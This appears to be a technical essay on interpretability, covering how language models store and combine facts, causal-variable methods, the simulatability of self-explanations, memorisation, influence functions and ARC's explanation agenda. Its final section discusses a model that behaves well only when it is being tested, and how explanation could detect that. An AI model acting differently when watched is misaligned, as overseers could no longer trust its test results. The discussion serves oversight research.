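The models did not succeed reliably. Even for the hidden cities, they got almost half of their answers wrong. They struggled to define more complicated functions, and did only 6% better than the baseline at combining two. When training mixed two functions without naming them, the models did poorly at identifying the pair. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, but both models are now old. Treutlein and colleagues had also chosen tasks that would demonstrate the ability.

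Mehri and Schütze propose a way to predict when a model will find such a hidden pattern. They took a relation that a model had already learned, such as the continent of each place, and assigned each continent an arbitrary animal. Without mentioning continents, they then gave the model statements about places, such as that the emblem of Italy in a certain novel shows a crab, and tested whether it would also give a crab to Munich, which is in Europe too.

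Across 70 relations and eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, success correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92 within each model) with how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's vector for the place before the new training. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the places appeared in text, and how many places and answers there were. When a model gave Munich the wrong animal, the error tended to match one of the answers the probe ranked highest.

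This correlation doesn't prove that the linear structure causes the success, but it is a useful warning about the second step in any inference. A model that can correctly answer which continent Munich is on may not be able to build on that fact when it learns something new.

### What the stored fact predicts

An account of the stored fact alone could be that the model has a link from "Ines Falk" to "Tokyo". This account predicts that the model will answer "Where does Ines live?" correctly when the question is asked in a form it has learned to handle. If a check shows that the model also knows Tokyo's language, the account predicts that the model will probably reach "Japanese" if it can reason in writing. Because the link runs from Ines to Tokyo, the account gives no reason to expect the model to answer a question about the flat with Ines's name.

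Knowing which facts the training text stated isn't enough to predict whether the model will say "Japanese" immediately. A researcher also has to know which layers store the fact, whether later layers can use it, and whether training has taught those layers the step from city to language. For City 50337, the stated facts let a researcher predict only the model's answers about distances, because the training text never said which city it was.

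A language model may not be able to use a stored fact as widely as a person could. A person who knows that Ines lives above the bakery can also say who lives there, and can usually guess what language she hears on the stairs.

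## Predicting answers on unseen inputs from internal mechanisms

If an explanation covers new prompts, it should help someone predict what the model does on them. Testing whether a circuit still works on other prompts comes close to this, but it doesn't predict any particular answer. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) identified steps by which a model answers ordinary prompts. They then changed the prompts in ways that caused more mistakes and used the steps to predict which of the new answers were right.

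The assumption is that a model that is consistently right must have a systematic way of doing the task. If it answers an unfamiliar prompt the same way, the answer is probably right. An answer reached another way could still be right, but there is less reason to trust it.

### Locating a causal variable

The method starts with a guess about the steps the model takes to answer. A *causal variable* is an intermediate quantity that the model computes and uses to reach its answer. For capitals, the simplest guess is that the model reads the country's name, retrieves its capital and outputs it, so the retrieved capital is the causal variable. The experiments on recall suggest looking for it in the vector at the country's last token, after the early layers have added facts about the country.

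Patching that whole vector wouldn't isolate the capital, because the vector also contains information about the country's language, its continent and the spelling of its name. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which looks for a few directions in the vector that carry the variable, then patches only the part of the vector that lies along them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a form of patching "in a transformed basis".

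Researchers call such a patch an *interchange intervention*. It takes two prompts, a base such as "The capital of France is" and a source such as "The capital of Mongolia is". If $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{source}}$ are the vectors at the countries' names, the base prompt continues with

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{source}}$$

The rows of the matrix $Q$ are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Multiplying a vector by $Q^\top Q$ keeps the part along these directions, and multiplying it by $I - Q^\top Q$ keeps the rest. The new vector therefore has Mongolia's value for the variable and France's values for everything else.

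In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors and one direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, France's vector is $(5, 0)$. Its part along that direction is $3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4)$, which leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$. Mongolia's vector is $(0, 10)$, and its part along the direction is $8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4)$. Replacing France's part with Mongolia's gives $(3.2, -2.4) + (4.8, 6.4) = (8, 4)$.

DAS finds $Q$ by training on many such pairs. For each pair $i$, the proposed chain determines the answer $y_i$ that the model should now give, in this case "Ulaanbaatar". Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only $Q$, so that these answers become more likely:

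$$\ell_Q = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid r_{\text{new},i})$$

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the model then gives the expected answer. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables means that every intervention has the same effect in the network as in the proposed chain.

In the original DAS method, the researcher has to work out how many directions a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version that also learns this number.

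Directions can score high even if they represent something other than the proposed variable. *Finding Alignments* reports a perfect match for a variable for whether one word's meaning entails another's, but the representation turned out to consist of parts identifying the individual words. In the capitals example, the directions might encode "Mongolia" rather than "Ulaanbaatar", and the swap would still produce "Ulaanbaatar" if later layers look up the capital.

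A researcher could tell these apart by making the same swap in "The language of France is". If the answer changes to "Mongolian", the directions encode more than the capital. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark built on facts about entities such as cities, tests how well methods separate one attribute from others in this way. A multi-task version of DAS did best on it in tests with Llama2-7B.

### Turning the swap into a prediction

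Huang and colleagues' main method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses the located variable to judge the model's answer to a new prompt:

1. Run the model on the test prompt and record its answer, right or wrong.
2. Save the value of the causal variable from that run.
3. Insert this value into $k$ other prompts, all of which the model normally answers correctly.
4. Count how often the model now gives the answer from step 1.

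If $x$ is the test prompt, $M(x)$ the model's answer to it and $M_{v(x)}(b_i)$ its answer to the background prompt $b_i$ after the swap, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[M_{v(x)}(b_i) = M(x)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The expected answer is the model's own, so the researcher doesn't need to know the right one.

Several background prompts are necessary because the answer $y$ also depends on parts of the vector outside the variable. One background prompt might favour or block an answer for reasons of its own. Huang and colleagues want the probability of the answer given only the variable's value $v$, which they get by averaging over the backgrounds $b$:

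$$P(y \mid v) = \sum_b P(y \mid v, b)\, P(b)$$

Suppose a researcher asks a model for four capitals in an unusual format, then inserts the variable from each prompt into ten ordinary prompts, such as "The capital of France is". These counts are invented.

| Country in the test prompt | Model's answer | Same answer after the swap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | Ulaanbaatar (right) | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
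| Kenya | Nairobi (right) | 7 of 10 | 0.7 |
| Australia | Sydney (wrong) | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| Burundi | Bujumbura (wrong since 2019) | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |

If seven of the other eight runs for Australia give "Canberra", the model evidently has the right capital stored, but the unusual format led it to answer "Sydney". The low score then correctly indicates a mistake. For Burundi, the model retrieves the country's outdated capital in the usual way, and the score is high. The method checks how the model reached its answer, so it can't detect a wrong fact that the model has learned well.

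Huang and colleagues summarise such scores with the *AUC-ROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer scores above every wrong one. The example has four pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in all but one pair, where Kenya's 0.7 falls below Burundi's 0.8, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75.

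### Five tasks and ten changes

Huang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks and changed each task's prompts in two ways. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), judging whether a price lies between two bounds, naming the country a city is in, with cities from RAVEL, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and obeying an instruction not to reveal anything about Harry Potter when asked which book a passage comes from.

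The changes, which included typing errors, other languages and longer passages, were meant to keep the task the same. They lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. "Out-of-distribution" here means different from the prompts on which the researchers found the mechanism, not different from the training data.

The main comparison was with the model's own confidence, the probability it gives to its answer. This was calculated in four ways, using the first few tokens or only the tokens that state the answer, each with and without dividing the logits by 2, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The table gives the AUC-ROC for seven of the ten changes, with the best of the four confidence scores for each.

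| Task | Change | Best confidence score | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Prices | Another currency sign | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Countries of cities | Different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Countries of cities | Another language | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| MMLU | A fifth option claiming that A is right | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded question | 0.739 | 0.772 |
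| Harry Potter | Longer passages | 0.931 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The comparison also favours the confidence scores, because it uses the best of the four for each change, and someone working with new prompts wouldn't know in advance which one to choose.

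Counterfactual simulation loses most of its advantage on unchanged prompts. It did best on the IOI and city tasks, but probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones did better on prices (0.955 to 0.907) and Harry Potter (0.940 to 0.919), and confidence did slightly better on MMLU (0.810 to 0.785). MMLU's subjects share little except the multiple-choice format. The only variable Huang and colleagues could use for it was the position of the chosen option, which doesn't capture how the model solves a problem in algebra or law.

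The probes illustrate why it matters where in the model a researcher looks. A probe trained on the vector at the last position of ordinary IOI prompts scored 0.822, but fell to 0.444, worse than guessing, when the wording changed. On the cities task, probes trained on the causal variable scored 0.910 and 0.917 after the two changes, almost as well as counterfactual simulation. Much of the gain on that task seems to come from finding the right part of the vector rather than from the swapping.

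### Cities in Suriname

The RAVEL task is similar to recalling capitals, except that the model has to name the country a city is in. The prompt gives one city and its country as an example, then a second city. Huang and colleagues found the variable for the country at the last token of the city's name, in layers 13 and 14.

The largest effect came from putting two cities in Suriname before a city from somewhere else, which lowered the model's accuracy from 90% to 78% or 72% (the paper gives both figures). Confidence became a poor guide to whether the answer was right, probably because two examples with the same country make the model more likely to repeat "Suriname" with high confidence. Counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. The vector at the new city's name may still contain the right country, so inserting its value into ordinary prompts would show that the model's answer doesn't match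 it.

They also tried the same change with six other countries. When both examples were in Vietnam, accuracy fell by only one point, and confidence (0.933) did as well as counterfactual simulation (0.932). With Panama, confidence scored 0.792 and counterfactual simulation 0.941. Counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947 for all seven countries, so its advantage over confidence depends on how badly the change disrupts the model. For the other change, which put the prompt's labels in Japanese and used an example from Japan, the difference was about the size of the variation between repetitions.

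On ordinary RAVEL prompts, counterfactual simulation also did much better than confidence for Llama-2-13B, scoring 0.877 compared with 0.649. Huang and colleagues didn't run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much computation.

### The price of a prediction

Confidence scores need no training, but Huang and colleagues had to learn their directions from data. For most tasks, they used 10,000 pairs drawn from 1,024 prompts that the model had answered correctly. They list needing no wrong answers as an advantage over probes, which must learn from both correct and wrong answers. But they chose the layer partly by its AUC-ROC on separate prompts, which can't be calculated without some wrong answers.

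The researcher also has to supply a plausible chain of steps and a way of reading the answer from the model's text. Comparing the probabilities of the first few tokens removes the need to read the answer from the text, but it lowered the AUC-ROC from 0.856 to 0.624 when the currency changed. Each judgement takes $k$ extra runs of the model. A method that needs less computation, and only checks whether the variable has a clearly recognisable value, generally did worse.

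DAS assumes that the variable lies along fixed directions, which may not be true for some concepts. The proposed chain can also be incomplete. In the price task, the chain had one variable for each bound, but the model seemed to answer "no" without checking the second bound if the first check failed.

Better control over a variable usually went with better predictions. Some representations in early layers were exceptions: researchers could swap them very reliably, but they predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not its final answer is right. If a model always recognises the name "Mongolia" but sometimes fails to retrieve the capital, finding "Mongolia" in its vectors won't help predict when it fails.

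The test sets contained equally many right and wrong answers, which makes the AUC-ROC easy to interpret but gives little information about everyday use. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a researcher sets a threshold that flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the researcher flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones, so half the flagged answers are right.

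The method also predicts only whether an answer is right. In the invented example, the researcher learns that "Sydney" is suspect, and the swaps suggest that the model has "Canberra" stored. But the researcher has to run the model on the test prompt to find out that it says "Sydney" and not "Melbourne".

### Explanations in words

In a test of *counterfactual simulatability*, a reader sees only a question, the model's answer and the model's own explanation, and predicts its answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can. The reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

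GPT-4 made such a mistake when it said a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because pork isn't commonly eaten in Morocco, but then denied that pork belly would be hard to find there.

The researchers calculated precision as the share of predictions that were correct, leaving out questions that the explanation didn't settle. On yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, precision was 81–84% for GPT-4 and about 77% for GPT-3.5, compared with 50% for guessing. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.02 or less). Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

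The 84% may not be due to the explanation, because a reader who expects GPT-4 to be right about penguins would predict many of its answers without the explanation. To measure what it adds, researchers need to compare predictions made with and without it.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations of its answers helped 28 people predict its answers to new questions. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but some led people to abandon a correct guess because of an irrelevant detail.

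Language models acting as the reader gained much more. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model gained less because it could already predict more of the answers without the explanation. The gain also depended on how the researchers constructed the related questions, so a single figure for an explanation's usefulness means little unless it is reported with those questions.

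### Evidence that self-explanations help

The best evidence in favour is in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026). They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make and explain a yes-or-no judgement about a described case, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted the original model's judgement of a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation. The similar cases came from real datasets and usually differed from the original in one or two features, such as the patient's age. The study used 7,000 such pairs across health, business and ethics.

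Because readers can already predict many answers, Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the remaining room for improvement an explanation fills:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

*Normalised simulatability gain* (NSG) is the accuracy gained from an explanation, as a share of the error rate without it. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models improved accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%.

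The explanations were much less helpful on moral dilemmas, where the NSG was only 6%. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction.

Any sensible explanation might help readers, not just the model's own, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. This is some evidence that a model's explanations contain information about its own decisions that other models' explanations lack. But explanations from other models provided most of the benefit.

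*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls self-explanations "questionably faithful" and argues that the usual tests overlook the randomness in a model's answers, which can differ each time it is asked the same question. Mayne and colleagues checked the effect of this randomness for two models. Even a reader who knew the most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of only 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual figures were about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

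Other tests ask the model to propose an edit to the question that would change its answer, then pose the edited question in a new conversation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) calls such explanations unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models more often propose edits that do change the answer. It also finds that one way of prompting made the edits more like the ones people would choose but less effective.

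### Internal evidence as an explanation

Researchers can also give the reader evidence from inside the model instead of the model's own words. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mistakes and other surprises that arose in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and had to predict whether such a change would affect the behaviour.

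Besides the conversation, the reader could use one of three tools that read the model's internal vectors. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two were models trained to describe vectors or answer questions about them. None of the tools improved the reader's predictions, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. For one tool, the outputs stated this causal link in 0.6% of the cases in which the change had an effect.

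This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because Karvonen and colleagues allowed the reader only to look at the model's vectors, not to change them. They excluded patching because they considered it close to running the experiment whose outcome the reader should predict. In Huang and colleagues' work, interventions had already established which directions influence the answer. A reader who has only a list of the concepts active in a vector must guess this.

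Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how changes would affect their own behaviour. The training improved their predictions considerably, even on kinds of prompt it didn't cover. But when the researchers tested two models of 8 billion parameters, each learned to predict the other as well as it learned to predict itself. Karvonen and colleagues therefore found no sign of special self-knowledge, unlike Mayne and colleagues, though they tested smaller models and a different skill.

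### What each test measures

Counterfactual simulation and simulatability both involve new prompts, but they make different demands on an explanation.

| | Counterfactual simulation | Simulatability of explanations in words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A causal variable located on many prompts | The model's explanation of one answer |
| Model's answer to the new prompt | Known | Unknown until after the prediction |
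| Prediction | Whether that answer is right | What the answer will be |
| Reader's own knowledge | Affects the choice of variable | Affects every prediction |

The second test is the only one in which someone predicts an answer before the model gives it, but it is less informative about how the model works. An explanation can help a reader predict well even if it only describes a pattern in the model's answers, and a reader can predict badly from a true explanation by misapplying it. The interventions in the first test provide evidence that the model uses the variable, but they still require running the model.

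Simulatability also works best for questions with few possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that a reader can infer from an explanation that a summary will mention the Olympic opening ceremony, but not the exact words. Questions about capitals have short answers, but there are nearly two hundred possible ones. If a model explains "Paris" by saying that Paris is the seat of the French government, a reader can reasonably expect it to name the seat of government for Mongolia too. To predict the answer, the reader still has to know that this is Ulaanbaatar and whether the model knows it.

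## Facts that no general rule explains

Someone can understand exactly how a model retrieves capitals and still be unable to work out that Mongolia's is Ulaanbaatar. They need separate information for Mongolia and for almost every other country, and the amount of that information can be calculated.

Suppose someone has a list of 195 countries and a shuffled list of their capitals, and has to match them without knowing any geography. With three countries, there would be 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible ways to do it. With 195 countries there are 195!, and picking out the right one takes

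$$\log_2(195!) \approx 1{,}207 \text{ bits}$$

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities. The average is 6.2 bits per country. The first country takes 7.6 bits, because any of the 195 cities could be its capital, and the last takes none, because only one city remains.

The names of eleven capitals, including Mexico City, Kuwait City and Singapore, contain the country's full name. Matching these first saves about 83 bits, minus the few needed to state the rule. Even someone who could tell from every city's name which continent it is on would need about 790 bits to match the countries and capitals within each continent. The rule that a capital is usually the largest city hardly helps, because applying it requires knowing which country each city is in, which already determines the matching.

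A shared rule for reading out capitals, such as Hernandez and colleagues' linear rule, doesn't reduce the 1,207 bits. If a developer shuffled all the capitals and trained a model on the shuffled pairs, a rule of the same form could presumably read those out too, from different country vectors. A rule that would work equally well for any of the 195! pairings doesn't identify the true one. If the rule's matrix contains facts about particular countries, those facts are part of the table, so they don't make it any shorter.

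The table would fit into 151 bytes, although the spelling of the names takes up more. Allen-Zhu and Li later estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the pairing would need about 600 of GPT-2 XL's 1.5 billion parameters. Models therefore have plenty of room for it, but no explanation that predicts all 195 answers can be much shorter than the table. The pairing is an *empirical regularity*, a pattern learned from data that has no shorter explanation within the model.

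### Inside the lookup

It might still be possible to explain how the network looks up an entry in the table. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to do this neuron by neuron for a simpler table than the one for capitals. Given a prompt like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Pythia-2.8b had to name the right sport for about 1,500 athletes, who all played baseball, basketball or American football. With three possible answers, storing each athlete's sport takes at most 1.6 bits.

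The researchers, from Google DeepMind, located the lookup. The first layers combine the parts of the athlete's name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this into a vector from which a simple linear rule can read the sport, and attention heads in later layers carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The steps before and after those five MLPs were fairly easy to describe, but the project stalled on the MLPs themselves, which contain about 50,000 neurons.

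The team had two main hypotheses. In the simpler one, individual neurons recognise combinations such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and directly add the right sport, so none of the five MLPs needs the output of another. Experiments ruled this out by showing that the MLPs depend considerably on one another. In the second hypothesis, the earlier MLPs scramble the name into a code that differs sharply even between similar names, and the later ones look up the code. A strict version of this also failed, although the researchers thought the idea might be partly true.

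They then trained a toy network to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels. They knew all of its training data and could generate as much more as they liked, but the network was no easier to understand. They found no small set of neurons responsible for an answer and no meaningful intermediate states.

In the fourth post of the series, the Google DeepMind team argues that we should expect this of pure memorisation. A network that adds numbers has useful intermediate results, such as whether to carry a one. The carry means the same thing in thousands of sums, so someone who finds it in a few can predict what it will do in others. In a purely arbitrary table, the only thing that matters about an entry is which entry it is. If a neuron is active for France, Peru and Mongolia, and the three have nothing relevant in common, we can describe what the neuron detects only by listing them. An explanation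 made of such lists is no shorter than the table, and checking part of it doesn't tell us whether the rest is right.

I think this argument is convincing for arbitrary labels, but athletes' sports are not completely arbitrary. A person's name gives hints about where they are from, and some sports are more popular in some places than others. A failed search also doesn't prove that there was nothing to find.

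*Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models that learned reasoning tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, from data with some wrong answers. The models eventually memorised the wrong answers perfectly but still computed the right ones internally. The circuits for memorised and calculated answers overlapped heavily, and disrupting the calculation also disrupted the memorised answers. The models had spread the memory across several input tokens and the intermediate results of the real calculation, rather than storing a direct link from each question to its wrong answer.

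So memorisation can have meaningful intermediate steps when a model builds it on top of a rule. This doesn't refute the Google DeepMind team's argument, because the steps come from the addition and don't explain why a particular sum has a particular wrong answer. No such rule determines a country's capital, but a model may well reuse what it knows about the country's language or region when it stores the capital. Parts of the lookup could then be easier to interpret than a table of random labels.

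Another approach separates memorised content from shared mechanisms without interpreting either. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* measures how sharply the loss rises when the network's weights move in a given direction. Moving the weights that handle attention or composition raises the average loss steeply because it affects many texts, while moving those that store the capital of Tuvalu hardly raises it because it affects very few. Removing the directions in which the loss hardly rises suppresses memorised content. The method needs only the model and some unlabelled text.

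The accompanying paper reports that this edit damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts but largely spared logical reasoning and the ability to find facts in a given text. Addition has a general rule, so evidently a model doesn't always apply general rules through its widely shared mechanisms.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

If nothing inside the model explains why it pairs Mongolia with Ulaanbaatar, the explanation must be in the training text. *Influence functions* estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer by approximating how the answer would change if the document had counted slightly more during training.

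Let $J(\theta)$ be the average training loss for a network with parameters $\theta$. Giving a document $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ means that training minimises

$$J(\theta) - \epsilon \log p_\theta(z)$$

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ shows how the parameters shift:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)$$

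The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of $J$, which describe how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the shift by the gradient for the answer $a$ to a prompt $q$ gives the document's influence:

$$I(z) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid q)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)$$

In an invented network with two parameters, the curvature is 4 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and the gradient for the answer is $(1, 1)$. A document with the gradient $(2, 0)$ has an influence of $2/4 = 0.5$. One with the gradient $(0, 1)$ has an influence of $1/0.5 = 2$, although its gradient is half as long. Few other documents constrain the second parameter, so a single one can change it a lot. A rare fact can depend heavily on a handful of pages for the same reason.

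For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum, which it usually doesn't for large models. Finally, the formula describes the effect of slightly changing one document's weight. If 10,000 pages state that Paris is the capital of France, each may have almost no influence, even though the model learned the fact from them.

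Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the method to compare factual recall with reasoning. For two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line.

Each factual question depended on a largely different set of documents. For mathematical problems of the same type, a document that influenced one answer tended to have a similar influence on the others, even when the problems used different numbers. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents for that question 55% of the time for the smaller model and 37% for the larger one. For the mathematical problems, the figures were about 7% and zero. The influential documents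 for these problems often showed how to do the calculation, for example as a formula or in code.

This fits the count of bits well. The method for finding a slope is the same for every line, so a model can learn it from many documents, but a page about Mongolia doesn't help it answer questions about Burkina Faso. However, the sample covered only a small part of the training text, which may be why it lacked the answers to so many factual questions.

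Tyler Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided this limit by searching the whole training text of an 8-billion-parameter model, about 160 billion tokens. They found that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence the answer. Keyword search was better than their influence method at finding passages that stated the fact, but training the model a little further on the influence method's passages raised the probability of the answer more. The passages that stated a fact and those that most influenced the answer became more alike as models grew and trained on more text.

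OLMoTrace (2025) searches the trillions of tokens the OLMo models were trained on for text that matches a model's output. Such a search can therefore show that the training text contained the answer, but not that the model learned it there. Influence functions come closer to showing what caused the answer. Both methods explain a single output and have to be run again for the next country.

### "Obama" after "Barack"

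The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to explain everything a network does in a mathematical form that a computer can use, whether or not people can read it. ARC aims to calculate how likely a model is to do something catastrophic, even if the model has never done so in a test. It therefore needs to decide which patterns it can accept as given and which it has to explain.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, thinks this is where the programme is most likely to fail. ARC recommends his posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

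Matolcsi gives the example of GPT-2 continuing "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in American history, which the network doesn't contain, so an explanation of the network has to accept the pattern as given. But when a model behaves well in every test whose prompt asks it to, it is also following a pattern from its training. If researchers accept that pattern as given too, they will never find out whether the model behaves well only because it is being tested.

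When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was to use an automatic search for explanations instead of drawing a line. The search would have a fixed budget of computation, and a score would reward it for finding the most important explanations. Matolcsi argues that nobody knows how to design such a score. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. If the score rewards deeper explanations, the search might use up its budget rediscovering a theory of gravity that the model never had, before it gets to any deception. If the score allows both facts to go unexplained, it might also allow the model's good behaviour to go unexplained.

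Limiting the search to explaining what the model itself understands may not always work. Matolcsi doubts that it even makes sense to ask what is understood by a tiny network that finds the second-largest number in a list.

### Explaining everything the network computes

A reply posted in 2026 is almost certainly by Paul Christiano. Its author mentions being back at ARC, and *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) announced in August that he had become ARC's executive director.

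Christiano concedes that the objection had force in 2025, when ARC still expected to accept some facts about computations as given, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Anyone who accepts that could equally accept as given that the model tells the truth. ARC has since given up this position and now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a certain opponent, researchers should be able to derive that figure from the rules and the two programs, more accurately than by playing many games.

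ARC would accept facts as given only if they concern inputs from an unknown source, and would prefer the simplest ones that suffice. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact about text, and a tiny part of the network represents it. The fact that a certain model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC wouldn't accept it. Some data has no simpler description. For example, nothing shorter than a full list explains the values of a randomly chosen function. The pairing of countries with their capitals is close to this case.

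*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center, gives a reason for treating text and networks so differently. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework rather than relationships, so researchers have to count. Counting is safe because nothing has optimised people's questions to mislead researchers. But training optimises a network to look good, so its good behaviour on a sample is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

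One version of Matolcsi's worry remains. "Helpful assistants in the training text do as they are asked" is a simple fact about text, and it seems to explain why a model does the same. On ARC's view, it explains only what the text was like, and this model's response to a new prompt has to follow from its weights. Similarly, the training text includes the statement that Paris is the capital of France, but that doesn't determine whether a model will answer "Paris" after a colon. The distinction is clear in principle, but it is unclear whether anyone can apply it to a real network.

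### An estimator with a budget

ARC's new plan depends on what it calls the *matching sampling principle*, which Eric Neyman set out in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). The usual way to find out how a network behaves on average is to run it on random inputs. With $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The principle holds that for every network there is an explanation $\pi$, roughly as long as the network's list of parameters, that lets an estimator $G$ do at least as well in the same time:

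$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the network, $x$ a random input and $c$ a randomly chosen question about the network. The same explanation has to serve for all the questions. Without $c$, it could just be the one average that the estimator has to find.

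The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC can't yet define precisely. Mainly, this means it may never assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of the 100 inputs examined. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, where $2^n$ is the number of possible inputs, until an explanation gave reason to expect 1 on other inputs.

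Neyman uses another example to show how the estimator handles details that have no explanation. A circuit reads 100 bits, but only the first ten affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation includes the fact that only ten bits matter, but not the 49%, because there is no reason for that figure. The estimator finds it by checking all 1,024 cases. If it has time to check only 512, it assumes 50% for the rest.

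This is why Christiano thinks ARC no longer needs a score to decide what is worth explaining. Learned structure goes into the explanation, and the estimator captures more of the random detail as its budget grows. The approach gives up only the aim of finding an explanation shorter than the network. It is compatible with the count of capitals, because an explanation as long as the network has room for a table of 1,207 bits.

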